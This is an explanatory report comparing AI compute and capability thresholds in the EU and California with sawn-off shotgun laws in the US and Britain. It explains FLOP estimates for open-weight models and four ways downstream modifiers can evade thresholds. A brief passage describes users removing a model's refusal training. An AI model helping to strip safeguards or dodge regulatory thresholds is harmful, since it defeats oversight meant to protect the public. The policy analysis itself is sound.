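# Can AI Model Thresholds Be Evaded After Release? A Comparison with Sawn-off Shotgun Law

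## What it means to cross a threshold after release

Weapons laws often set thresholds by physical measurement. In several countries, a shotgun below a certain length counts as a short-barrelled shotgun and falls under much stricter rules than an ordinary sporting gun. An owner who cuts down the barrel can bring the gun under those rules, perhaps decades after the maker sold it lawfully. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to use similar thresholds. They place extra duties on developers of the most powerful models, which they identify by the amount of computation used in training or by what the models can do. A developer may release a model below the threshold, and other people may then modify it.

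Whether other people can change a model after release depends on what the developer releases. A language model is a program built around a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds in text broken into tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm nudges the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens and produces the model's general abilities. In a shorter second stage, post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests.

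Many companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can monitor use and withdraw the model if necessary. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes such a release in July 2026, in which Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, posted the full weights of Kimi K3 under a licence that lets users download, modify and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished weights, usually with far less computation than the original run. The organisation that trained and released the model is the original developer, and anyone who changes it afterwards is a downstream modifier. Once the weights are public, the original developer cannot recall the copies and may never learn what a modifier did with one.

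### Estimating training compute

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The usual estimate for a whole training run is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is approximately the number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computation, which adds 4.

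Many recent models need a correction. In a mixture-of-experts design the network contains a large number of separate blocks, and only a few of them operate on any one token, so the formula should use the active parameters and leave out the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model of April 2026, is a good case to work through. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, gives it 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 33 trillion training tokens. Then

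6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large public database of models, lists the same figure. If the calculation had used all 1.6 trillion parameters, the result would have been about 3.2 × 10^26, more than thirty times too high.

That sum covers only pre-training. DeepSeek followed it with several further stages, and if these used a little over 3 per cent as much computation as pre-training, the total exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

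If a developer does not disclose parameters or tokens, an outsider can sometimes estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. When that isn't possible, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. When its researchers tested this method on models whose compute they already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025 they identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that they thought were below that level but could not rule out.

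### Why compute, and what a capability threshold measures instead

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which extra legal rules apply to a model. According to the European Commission's guidance on the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models. Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce the systemic risks it may pose, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

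A compute threshold appeals to lawmakers because the developer knows the figure early, even though computation is not dangerous in itself. The Act's recitals, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, observe that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a team that had 512 processors for about 70 days, converted that into a fixed FLOP budget, and only then considered the model's design. A provider in the EU must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Tests of ability cannot give notice this early, because the finished model does not exist yet.

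Compute also tracks ability, but only loosely, and less well over time. Epoch AI finds that better techniques and data cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance to about a third each year. If that rate holds, performance that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 10^24 in a little over two years, and a fixed threshold will miss it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, already shows this drift. Mistral Large 2, a French model from 2024 trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, scores about 129. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used less than half as much compute and scores about 150, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. A regulator relying on compute alone would put Mistral Large 2 in the stricter class even though it is less capable.

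Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced in *EU AI Act*, the test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and exceeding the FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that it does. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that it falls short of the most advanced models, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, regardless of what it took to train. The abilities at issue include expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is part of California's definition of catastrophic risk. Testers have to give a model tasks to measure its abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found the model about equal to Anthropic's Claude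 Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and to the older Opus 4.5 on longer exercises in simulated networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still well behind the best closed American models.

Tests of this kind measure something much closer to the harm a lawmaker has in mind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an example from October 2026, in which the successor model, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each affected release. No one could have learned this from a FLOP count. But tests come late, they can miss abilities that the testers did not know how to draw out, and their results apply only to the version tested, which matters a great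 deal for an open-weight model.

### Where open-weight models stand

Epoch AI estimates that most of the recent open-weight models were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The open-weight models above that level are mostly older and weak by today's standards.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
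| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just below 10^25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
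| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |

None of these comes near 10^26. The models that Epoch places above that threshold, such as xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, are closed. Those estimates are also uncertain. Epoch put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 in its mid-2025 list and at 3.8 × 10^26 in its 2026 table, so its estimate crossed California's threshold without any change to the model.

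Some of the strongest open models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, have no Epoch estimate. For Kimi K3, the formula at least sets bounds. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active. The model would therefore pass 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion training tokens and 10^26 after about 160 trillion. Sixteen trillion is modest by current standards. DeepSeek used twice that, and 160 trillion would be nearly five times DeepSeek's total. Kimi K3 is thus very probably above the European threshold and probably below the Californian one.

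Smaller designs, by contrast, can perform well while making a compute threshold harder to reach. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) presents an open model with only 23 billion active parameters. The model ranks first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and of agentic work, in which a model takes a series of actions by itself. On one banking test, it beat both of the GPT-5.6 versions in the comparison. It would need to be trained on more than 70 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

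A capability threshold would sort these models quite differently. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Open-weight models have therefore tended to cross a given threshold for general ability less than half a year after closed models. Epoch measured a longer lag in cyber abilities, of six to seven months, in October.

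### Four kinds of evasion

"Evading" a threshold after release can refer to at least four acts, which differ in what changes and in which kind of threshold they defeat. Evasion need not be intentional, since someone who modifies a model may cross a threshold without knowing that it exists.

One way to cross a threshold after release is to add compute until the total passes the limit. This is the closest parallel to sawing off a shotgun, because in both cases a measured quantity crosses a stated limit. A model that starts near the limit needs very little extra training to cross it. About a trillion more tokens would bring DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute up to the European limit of 10^25 FLOP. Downstream companies do train on a large scale. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2, and Digital Applied's *Kimi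 K2.5* (2026) mentions that the compute behind Composer 2 was split one quarter to three quarters. If Kimi K2.5's original training was the quarter, the total is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the European limit. If it was the three quarters, the total is about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still under. There is no sign that Cursor was trying to avoid any rule.

Training a model further after release evades a compute threshold that counts only the original developer's compute. It does not necessarily take the model over a capability threshold, since a model can be trained much further without learning anything dangerous. Lawmakers can count the later training toward the total, as California does, or hold the modifier responsible once the added compute is large enough, which the Commission's guidelines define as more than a third of the original compute. Both approaches require knowing how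 much compute was used, and a model's weights contain no reliable record of this, whereas an inspector can measure a shotgun's barrel directly.

**Adding capability while staying under the line.** Someone who wants to improve a model at a narrow task can train it on a small amount of specialised material. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a billion tokens would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.003 per cent of the compute used in the original run, which is too little to matter under any compute threshold in force. How much capability such training can add has to be measured by experiment. Capability can also rise without further training, because some "reasoning" models do better when they use more computation on each answer. For that reason, Epoch AI does not infer these models' training compute from their scores. A compute threshold fails against both kinds of change. A capability threshold also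 fails if the model was tested only before release, but it works if someone tests the modified version or if the original developer tested likely modifications in advance.

**Removing safeguards.** The modifier undoes the post-training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, so it gives answers it was already capable of giving. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily get round the safeguards of open models because no one controls access to the models. Removing the safeguards takes so little computation that the model stays on the same side of a compute threshold.

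The effect of removing safeguards on a capability threshold depends on how testers measured the capability. If they asked the model dangerous questions with its safeguards on and counted refusals as failures, it would be rated below the threshold, and removing the safeguards would reveal a capability that had been above it all along. If they disabled refusals before testing, removing the safeguards later would not change the score, and the threshold would still apply as before. But any decision to allow release because of the safeguards would no longer be justified. Removing safeguards is more like taking the lock off a gun cabinet than shortening a shotgun's barrel.

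**Moving ability into a new, smaller model.** In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, without needing to copy the teacher's weights. According to Fortune, the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 in a similar way, to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

Distillation evades a compute threshold by dividing the computation between two models, a teacher and a student trained on its outputs. DeepSeek made one of its published students by further training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama models of that size took 6.9 to 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that R1 took 3.5 × 10^24. Together they took between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold. If only the computation that went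 into the student's own weights counts, the student stays under the threshold, as does its teacher. A capability threshold applies to the student as it would to any other model, however the computation is counted, provided that somebody tests it. The teacher's developer has no reason to test the student and may not know that it exists.

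## The United States: permits, tax stamps and the short-barrelled shotgun

Since 1934, the United States has had a federal rule for owners who shorten a lawful gun past a measured limit. Congress passed the National Firearms Act (NFA) that year in response to the gang violence of Prohibition, such as the St Valentine's Day Massacre in Chicago, where the killers carried Tommy guns and a sawn-off shotgun (Lickenbrock, 2026, *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act*). The Act put machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled shotguns and rifles under a system of permits, taxes and registration. An early draft also covered pistols and revolvers, but Congress took them out. The Act therefore controls a shotgun short enough to hide under a coat but not an ordinary handgun, which is easier to hide.

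Under the Act, an owner who wants to shorten a shotgun below the limit must ask the federal government first. That duty is still in the statute, but the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) has declined to enforce it since 9 October 2026.

### How an owner becomes a maker

The main limit is a barrel length of 18 inches (The Smoking Gun, *ATF Orders Franklin Armory to Retrieve Antithesis Rifles*). The Act covers any shotgun with a shorter barrel. It also covers any weapon under 26 inches in overall length that was made by modifying a shotgun, even if its barrel is at least 18 inches long.

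Even when a legal threshold is set in inches, there is room to dispute which category a gun belongs to. As part of a settlement, ATF reclassified two short-barrelled models from the manufacturer Franklin Armory as standard firearms, outside the special controls. About a month later, according to The Smoking Gun, ATF objected to the company's sale of a subsequent version.

*Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*, the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas that later undid much of this system, contains a full account of how it worked. The NFA regulates the "making" of a controlled weapon by anyone outside the licensed trade, and making includes "putting together, altering, any combination of these, or otherwise producing" one. Because altering counts as making, an owner who cuts down a shop-bought shotgun is in the same legal position as someone who builds a short one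 from parts. The original manufacturer has no duties under the NFA for that gun, no matter how many of its customers shorten theirs. In *Thompson/Center Arms* (1992), the Supreme Court considered the separate question of whether a set of parts can count as a controlled weapon before anyone assembles it.

Before cutting the barrel, the owner must file an application, Form 1, and wait for ATF to approve it. The application includes his fingerprints, photograph, date of birth and home address, and a description of the gun with its calibre and barrel length. He also notifies the chief local law enforcement officer, who can tell ATF of any reason to refuse. Until 2026 he also paid $200 and received a tax stamp as proof. When ATF approves the application, it registers the gun to him in a central registry, the National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record. The owner engraves a serial number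 on the gun and must keep proof of registration for as long as he has the gun. If he sells it, lends it or gives it away, the transfer needs another application and, under the old rules, another $200.

The $200 tax set in 1934 was worth roughly $5,000 in today's money. A federal appeals court later described it as an attempt to tax these weapons "out of existence". Congress never raised it. By 2025 inflation had removed about 96 per cent of its original value, and the forms and the waiting had become a larger burden than the tax itself. Because the amount was fixed in statute, the tax served its purpose less well over time, as a fixed compute threshold also does.

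An owner who skips these steps risks up to ten years in prison, a fine of $10,000 and the loss of the gun. Because the offence can be a felony, he may also lose the right to own any firearm for life. The Act separately prohibits making a controlled weapon without approval, possessing one that somebody else made without approval, and possessing one not registered to the holder. An unlawfully shortened shotgun therefore remains unlawful for everyone who later receives it, and prosecutors can charge a holder without finding out who shortened it.

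### Confession and knowledge

The Supreme Court set two limits on this system. Both concern people caught with a controlled weapon that they had not registered.

Before 1968 the Act required anyone who possessed a controlled weapon to register it, unless he had obtained or made it legally. The duty therefore fell almost entirely on people who had already broken the law, and registering meant admitting this to the government. Miles Haynes, who was charged with possessing an unregistered firearm, argued that the requirement violated his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968) the Supreme Court agreed, by seven votes to one. A person who properly claimed this right had a complete defence to charges of failing to register a weapon and of possessing an unregistered one. An owner who had clearly broken the rules on making a weapon therefore had a strong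 defence against the charge of not registering it.

Congress repaired the Act within the year, in part of the Gun Control Act of 1968. A maker must now register a gun before making it, and a seller or donor must register it to the next holder before handing it over. Someone who already holds an unregistered gun no longer has a duty to register it, and has no way to do so. Congress opened a single 30-day amnesty for existing weapons in late 1968. It also barred prosecutors from using what an applicant writes on the forms as evidence of an earlier or simultaneous offence. The Court upheld the new arrangement in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

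The repair made the system depend entirely on advance permission. An owner who shortened a shotgun without permission in 1990 could not make it legal by coming forward in 2020. The self-incrimination problem in *Haynes* arises only where crossing the line is itself a crime. If developers may lawfully cross a compute threshold and take on extra duties when they do, nobody is forced to confess to a crime.

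The second limit is that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew of the features that brought his gun under the Act, although they need not prove he knew the Act required registration. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Police had found Harold Staples with a rifle modified to fire automatically, which made it a machine gun in law. He testified that it had never fired automatically for him and that he had not known it could. The trial judge told the jury that the prosecution did not have to prove he knew, and the Supreme Court reversed his conviction by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that millions of Americans lawfully own guns, so having one does not alert a person that he may be committing a crime. It was unwilling to assume that Congress meant to imprison people for ten years over a feature they had not noticed. The Court had ruled for the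 government in *Freed* because that case involved hand grenades, which people expect the law to restrict.

*Staples* is little help to an owner who cuts down a barrel himself, since he knows what he did. It matters more for someone who later acquires the gun, but a jury can infer knowledge from a gun's appearance, and a heavily shortened shotgun is easy to recognise. Knowledge is in doubt when the barrel is only slightly too short, as with a second-hand gun that is half an inch under the limit and that the buyer never measured. In this respect a modified language model is closer to Staples's rifle than to a sawn-off shotgun, because a person who downloads the weights cannot tell by looking at the file what somebody has trained into the model.

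### A tax of zero dollars

On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut the National Firearms Act's making and transfer taxes to $0 for short-barrelled shotguns, short-barrelled rifles, silencers and "any other weapons", a legal category that includes concealable weapons such as pen guns. The change took effect on 1 January 2026. Congress kept the $200 tax on machine guns and destructive devices, such as grenades, and kept the forms, registry and penalties for all these weapons. In the first months of 2026, an owner still needed permission to shorten a shotgun but no longer had to pay the tax.

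The Smoking Gun's *Trump's ATF Boasts of Wins After Shift in Priorities* quotes an ATF statement that the agency had already processed more NFA forms in 2026 than in all of 2025, when owners and dealers transferred 2,195,034 NFA weapons. ATF had also shortened its processing times, so the increase reflects faster work as well as more applications. Most of the applications were probably for silencers, and the registry holds about 6.9 million of them.

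Gun-rights groups, manufacturers and individual owners had sued on the day the President signed the bill, and 15 states joined them. Congress can legislate only under powers listed in the Constitution. In *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court had upheld the NFA as a tax, with registration as a means of collecting it. The plaintiffs' main argument was that once the tax was zero, registration no longer helped to collect anything.

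Judge James Wesley Hendrix ruled for them on 5 August 2026. He reasoned that a tax has to produce at least some revenue, and that the rules on making, transferring and possessing these weapons no longer supported any. The government replied that an annual NFA tax of $500 or $1,000 on businesses that deal in such weapons had survived, and that the forms helped to enforce it. For instance, it argued, someone who files one Form 1 after another may be running an unlicensed factory. Hendrix answered that the business tax has its own registration rules, and that the government's theory would let Congress put a $1 tax on grocers and then require fingerprints from everyone who wanted broccoli. He also found the connection between the forms and the business tax weak, because the government's figures showed that in 2025 ATF had rejected 691 applications over problems with that tax, out of nearly 2.2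 million weapons transferred, or about 0.03 per cent.

The government also argued that Congress could have passed the same rules under its power to regulate interstate commerce, the basis of the Gun Control Act. Hendrix accepted that Congress may legislate under more than one power, but found no sign that it had used this one. The challenged rules are in the tax code and do not mention commerce, but two neighbouring provisions of the NFA do.

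This half of the ruling is easier to contest than the arguments about revenue and the business tax. The Supreme Court has long held that a law's validity does not depend on Congress naming the right power, as Hendrix acknowledged. A panel of the appeals court above him had also written, in *United States v. Ardoin* (1994), that the NFA could be upheld under the commerce power. Hendrix treated that passage as a non-binding aside, outdated by later Supreme Court decisions. A higher court might well have disagreed.

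Hendrix did not decide whether the Second Amendment protects these weapons. Short-barrelled shotguns would have been the hardest for the plaintiffs to defend, because in *United States v. Miller* (1939) the Supreme Court refused to extend the Amendment to such a gun without evidence that it was useful to a militia. One of the two groups of plaintiffs left shotguns out of its Second Amendment claim.

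On this reasoning, Congress could easily fix the defect. It could restore a tax, and even a small one might be enough, since Hendrix required only some revenue. It could also pass the registration rules again under the commerce power.

### From one lawsuit to the whole country

The injunction was narrow because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that a federal judge may generally protect only the parties before the court. Hendrix barred enforcement against the plaintiffs, their members, and their customers when they buy from those businesses. He delayed the order for seven days so the government could ask a higher court to suspend it.

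The government let the deadline pass without asking. CNN reported that officials from the White House, the Justice Department and ATF had debated the deadline, and that some sided with groups that wanted the Act gutted. The day before it passed, 47 Republican and allied lawmakers wrote to urge the Attorney General not to appeal (Office of Senator Daines, 2026). *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (Lickenbrock, 2026) describes how gun groups and influencers celebrated by staging the purchase of a silencer without the usual procedures. *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the rules an American had to follow depended on whether he belonged to the right organisation.

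Pressure also came from the other direction. In a letter of 4 September published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2026), the signatories asked whether the Justice Department would appeal and whether it would keep defending the Act in similar cases in Missouri and Kentucky. The same day, a group of states opposed a separate ATF proposal to loosen its NFA regulations, in comments released by the California Attorney General (2026).

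Sources cited in CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling* said the President personally ordered the Justice Department to let the decision stand. The Solicitor General told Congress on 24 September that there would be no appeal, according to the timeline in The Dispute Index's *Was ATF right to stop enforcing registration requirements for silencers* (2026).

ATF then went much further than the injunction required. In an announcement of 9 October, reprinted in WBIW's *ATF issues guidance on National Firearms Act transfers* (2026), it said it would stop requiring anyone to apply before making or transferring the untaxed weapons, and would stop enforcing registration and the related rules for them. The judge had said he had no power to extend the injunction to people outside the lawsuit, but the Attorney General used his discretion over enforcement to apply the policy to them. ATF's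 director, Robert Cekada, said the agency was following "the direction from the President, Congress, and the courts" and would concentrate on violent crime. ATF says people can still register a weapon voluntarily.

Gun-rights organisations welcomed both steps. Erich Pratt of Gun Owners of America called the August ruling one of the greatest Second Amendment victories in a century. The National Rifle Association credited both legislation and litigation, while the Second Amendment Foundation praised the October policy but kept asking for a permanent legal solution. The head of the retailer Silencer Central announced that his company would ship to 30,000 dealers so that customers could leave a shop with a silencer the same day.

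Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws and publishes The Smoking Gun, took the opposite view. Its federal counsel, Jack Budish, called the August decision "the antithesis of public safety". Lickenbrock (2026), in *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA "Liberty and Justice For All"*, expects more people to make short-barrelled guns and silencers that police cannot trace, and points out that private sellers in some states can now pass them on without a background check. The Justice Department had made a similar case in a 2025 court filing, quoted by Everytown, Brady and Giffords (2026), which described the Act's targets as "particularly dangerous and easily concealable weapons".

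The safety argument is weaker for sawn-off shotguns than for short-barrelled rifles and silencers. Lickenbrock's modern examples are at least five mass shootings with short-barrelled AR-15 rifles and the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson with a silenced gun. The only sawn-off shotgun crime in that account dates from 1929. Critics can cite a federal appeals court that called the Act's list of weapons "both highly under- and over-inclusive", since it covers a shotgun with a 17-inch barrel but not ordinary pistols.

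### What is still unlawful

The duty to apply before shortening a shotgun remains in the statute, because only Congress, not ATF, can repeal it. The Gun Control Act of 1968 also still applies in full. Section 922(b)(4) of that act forbids licensed dealers to sell or deliver short-barrelled rifles and shotguns without specific authorisation from the Attorney General. NSSF (2026), the gun industry's trade association, told its members in August that this made the practical effect of the injunction narrower than it looked, and that only silencers and "any other weapons" were clearly free of restrictions. Since October, dealers have in effect been told to handle short-barrelled rifles and shotguns like conventional ones, with a background check. That instruction is consistent with NSSF's reading only if the Attorney General's new policy counts as the authorisation that section 922(b)(4) requires.

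Owners can also break the law by travelling. *About That SBR You Don't Have Registered With the ATF* (Knighton, 25 November 2026) explains that the owner of an unregistered short-barrelled rifle must still file a federal form before taking it to another state. The Gun Control Act applies the same rule to short-barrelled shotguns.

| Rule | Law | Position for short-barrelled shotguns since 9 October 2026 |
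|---|---|---|
| Approval before making or transfer | NFA | In the statute, but ATF does not enforce it |
| Registration | NFA | In the statute, but voluntary in practice |
| Making and transfer tax | NFA | $0 since 1 January 2026 |
| Attorney General's authorisation for dealer sales | Gun Control Act | In force |
| Background check by a dealer | Gun Control Act | In force |
| Federal form before interstate travel | Gun Control Act | In force |
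| State bans and permit rules | State law | In force where they exist |

Machine guns and destructive devices remain under the NFA in full, including the $200 tax.

State law now matters more. Some states restrict short-barrelled guns independently of federal law. Others tie their rules to the federal system, for example by allowing a weapon only if its owner has registered it under the NFA. On the day of ATF's announcement, the Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group, asked the attorneys general of 15 states to stop enforcing laws tied to the federal system (Knighton, 2026, *FPC Moves to End State-Level NFA Laws*). An owner in one of those states who relies on the federal policy and shortens a shotgun without registering it could break state law, so voluntary registration is presumably safer there.

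ATF has also warned that enforcement could resume. Lickenbrock quotes the agency's list of possible triggers, which includes a new tax passed by Congress, a court decision overturning the injunction, and a change of policy at the Justice Department. Unregistered weapons would then be contraband again. ATF adds that federal law does not generally allow an owner to register one late, and that no provision would automatically exempt guns made in the meantime. The limit on late registration results from the way the law was changed after *Haynes*. Someone who shortens a shotgun in 2026 without a Form 1, relying on ATF's announcement, might have a gun in 2029 that he can neither lawfully keep nor register.

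### Did the Act deter people from cutting down shotguns?

Ninety-two years of registration have produced surprisingly little evidence on this, because the registry covers only lawful weapons. According to ATF's commerce report for 2021, about 160,000 short-barrelled shotguns were registered, while Americans own tens of millions of ordinary shotguns. The total includes guns belonging to police forces, which also have to register them. It excludes guns that people shortened without registering them, which matter most here.

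The government's evidence in *Silencer Shop* gives a better measure of lawful conversion. Between 2016 and 2020, licensed manufacturers made 98.5 per cent of the short-barrelled shotguns in the system, so private owners filing a Form 1 made at most 1.5 per cent. Short-barrelled rifles carried the same tax, form and penalties, but manufacturers made only 88 per cent of those, which leaves up to 12 per cent for private makers. These burdens therefore cannot explain why the private share was smaller for shotguns. The most likely explanation is that few law-abiding owners wanted a shorter shotgun.

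Crime figures are even less helpful, because the FBI's homicide tables do not separate short shotguns from long ones. Of the 10,258 murders with firearms listed for 2019, 200 involved a shotgun of any length and 6,368 a handgun. In 3,281 cases the police had not reported the type of gun. Killings with sawn-off shotguns are evidently a small part of the total. That might be because the Act worked, or equally because a criminal who wants a gun he can hide buys a handgun, which Congress left out of the Act in 1934.

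A survey published in 1993 suggests that the threat of ten years in prison did little to restrain the people Congress was most worried about. Joseph Sheley and James Wright questioned 835 young men in juvenile correctional facilities in four states for the National Institute of Justice, and about half said they had owned a sawn-off shotgun. The figure can't be applied to gun owners in general, because the respondents were all in custody, some may have boasted, and the survey took place near the peak of American youth violence. Still, it is very hard to reconcile with the idea that the Act had made such guns scarce among young offenders.

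A proper test would compare places or periods with and without the rule, but the Act never allowed a good comparison. It took effect nationwide a few months after Prohibition ended, when there were other reasons for gang violence to fall. The end of enforcement in October 2026 does allow a comparison between states that have their own bans and states that relied on the federal one. But owners no longer have to file a Form 1, so most new conversions will leave no record, and researchers will have to count the sawn-off shotguns that police recover.

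## Britain and Canada: making the cut itself the crime

Under the US National Firearms Act, an owner may shorten a shotgun if he gets approval first. In England, Wales and Scotland, the Firearms Act 1968 makes the shortening itself an offence, and an owner cannot apply or pay for permission to do it. Canadian law allows a very short barrel if the shotgun was made that way, but prohibits it if somebody cut the gun down after it left the factory.

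### How a British gun changes class

British lawyers name the classes of gun after sections of the 1968 Act. An ordinary shotgun falls under section 2, the least strictly controlled class that requires a certificate. To qualify, it must have a smooth bore (no spiral grooves inside the barrel), a barrel at least 24 inches (61 cm) long, and either no magazine or a fixed one that holds at most two cartridges. Section 1 covers rifles and most shotguns that don't meet this definition. Section 5 lists prohibited weapons, which a person may have only with written authority from the Home Secretary or, in Scotland, the Scottish Ministers.

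The police issue certificates for section 1 firearms and section 2 shotguns. According to the Home Office's *Guide on Firearms Licensing Law* (2026), an applicant for a section 1 firearm must show a good reason for having it, such as regular work or sport. An applicant for a shotgun does not have to give a good reason, but the police can refuse him if they show that he has none. For section 5 weapons, the Home Office normally grants authority only where there is a legitimate commercial need.

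An owner who cuts the barrels of a double-barrelled shotgun to 20 inches moves the gun from section 2 to section 1, so his shotgun certificate no longer covers it. If he cuts the barrels below 30 cm or the whole gun below 60 cm, it becomes a prohibited weapon under section 5. Parliament added these limits in the Firearms (Amendment) Act 1997 to ban dangerous guns that are easy to hide. Those have mostly been handguns, but because the Act defines them by size, the ban also covers heavily cut-down shotguns. The US Congress, by contrast, kept short shotguns in its 1934 Act and took handguns out. The British ban has a few exemptions, including one that lets a person with the right certificate keep a very short smooth-bore gun in one of two small calibres for shooting vermin.

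The rules are stricter for self-loading shotguns, which reload themselves after each shot, and for pump-action shotguns, which the shooter reloads by sliding a grip. Except in one small calibre, these guns are prohibited if the barrel is under 24 inches or the whole gun is under 40 inches (102 cm). Cutting the barrel of a pump-action gun below 24 inches therefore makes it a prohibited weapon under section 5.

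The gap between sections 1 and 2 may narrow. In February 2025 the government committed to consult on bringing shotgun controls closer to those on other firearms, according to its reply to the UK Parliament petition *Do not merge section 1 & 2 regulations on firearms licenses*. A coroner had recommended stricter controls after the Plymouth shootings of August 2021. In September 2026 the Home Office was still promising the consultation "in due course", according to ShootingUK's *Shotgun licensing consultation 'in due course'* (2026). Bill Harriman of the shooting association BASC told the magazine that the police inspectorate had no evidence for its case. ShootingUK's *Shotgun licensing review revived, trade warns* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Gun Trade Association believed the Home Secretary had shelved the review and the inspectorate revived it in August. If the government did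 align the two certificates, cutting a shotgun's barrel to 20 inches would affect its licensing less, but would still be a crime.

### The offence and its penalties

Under section 4, anyone who shortens a shotgun's barrel to less than 24 inches commits an offence, whatever his reasons and whatever certificate he holds. The only exception allows a registered firearms dealer to cut away a defective part of a barrel if his sole purpose is to replace it and the finished barrel is at least 24 inches long. He may not cut a barrel down for a customer who wants a shorter gun, even if the customer has a certificate that would allow him to own one.

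Section 4 applies only to guns that meet the definition of a shotgun. In 1988 Parliament moved shotguns with larger magazines into section 1, which would have put them outside the offence. Section 6 of the Firearms (Amendment) Act 1988 therefore created a matching offence for smooth-bore guns covered by section 1, with a lower maximum sentence. Read literally, the two offences produce an odd result. Someone who cuts a double-barrelled gun from 28 inches to 20 faces up to seven years in prison, but someone who later cuts the same gun from 20 inches to 15 faces up to five, because by then it is a section 1 firearm.

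The maximum sentences below come from Schedule 6 of the Firearms Act 1968, except the one for the offence created in 1988, which comes from the 1988 Act. For most of these offences, a court can impose a fine, a prison sentence or both.

| Offence | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|
| Shortening a shotgun's barrel below 24 inches | 7 years |
| Shortening the barrel of a section 1 smooth-bore gun below 24 inches | 5 years |
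| Possessing a section 1 firearm without a certificate | 5 years |
| The same, if the gun is an unlawfully shortened shotgun | 7 years |
| Possessing a prohibited small firearm (barrel under 30 cm or under 60 cm overall) | 10 years |
| Manufacturing or selling a prohibited small firearm | Life |

Section 5 does not specify whether cutting down an existing gun counts as manufacturing a prohibited one. If it does, someone who makes the most drastic cut could face a life sentence.

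The seven-year maximum for possession applies to what the Act calls the aggravated form of the offence. A person without a certificate who is caught with a double-barrelled gun with a 20-inch barrel faces up to five years if the gun left the factory that way, and up to seven if the barrel was unlawfully cut to that length, even if they had no part in the cutting.

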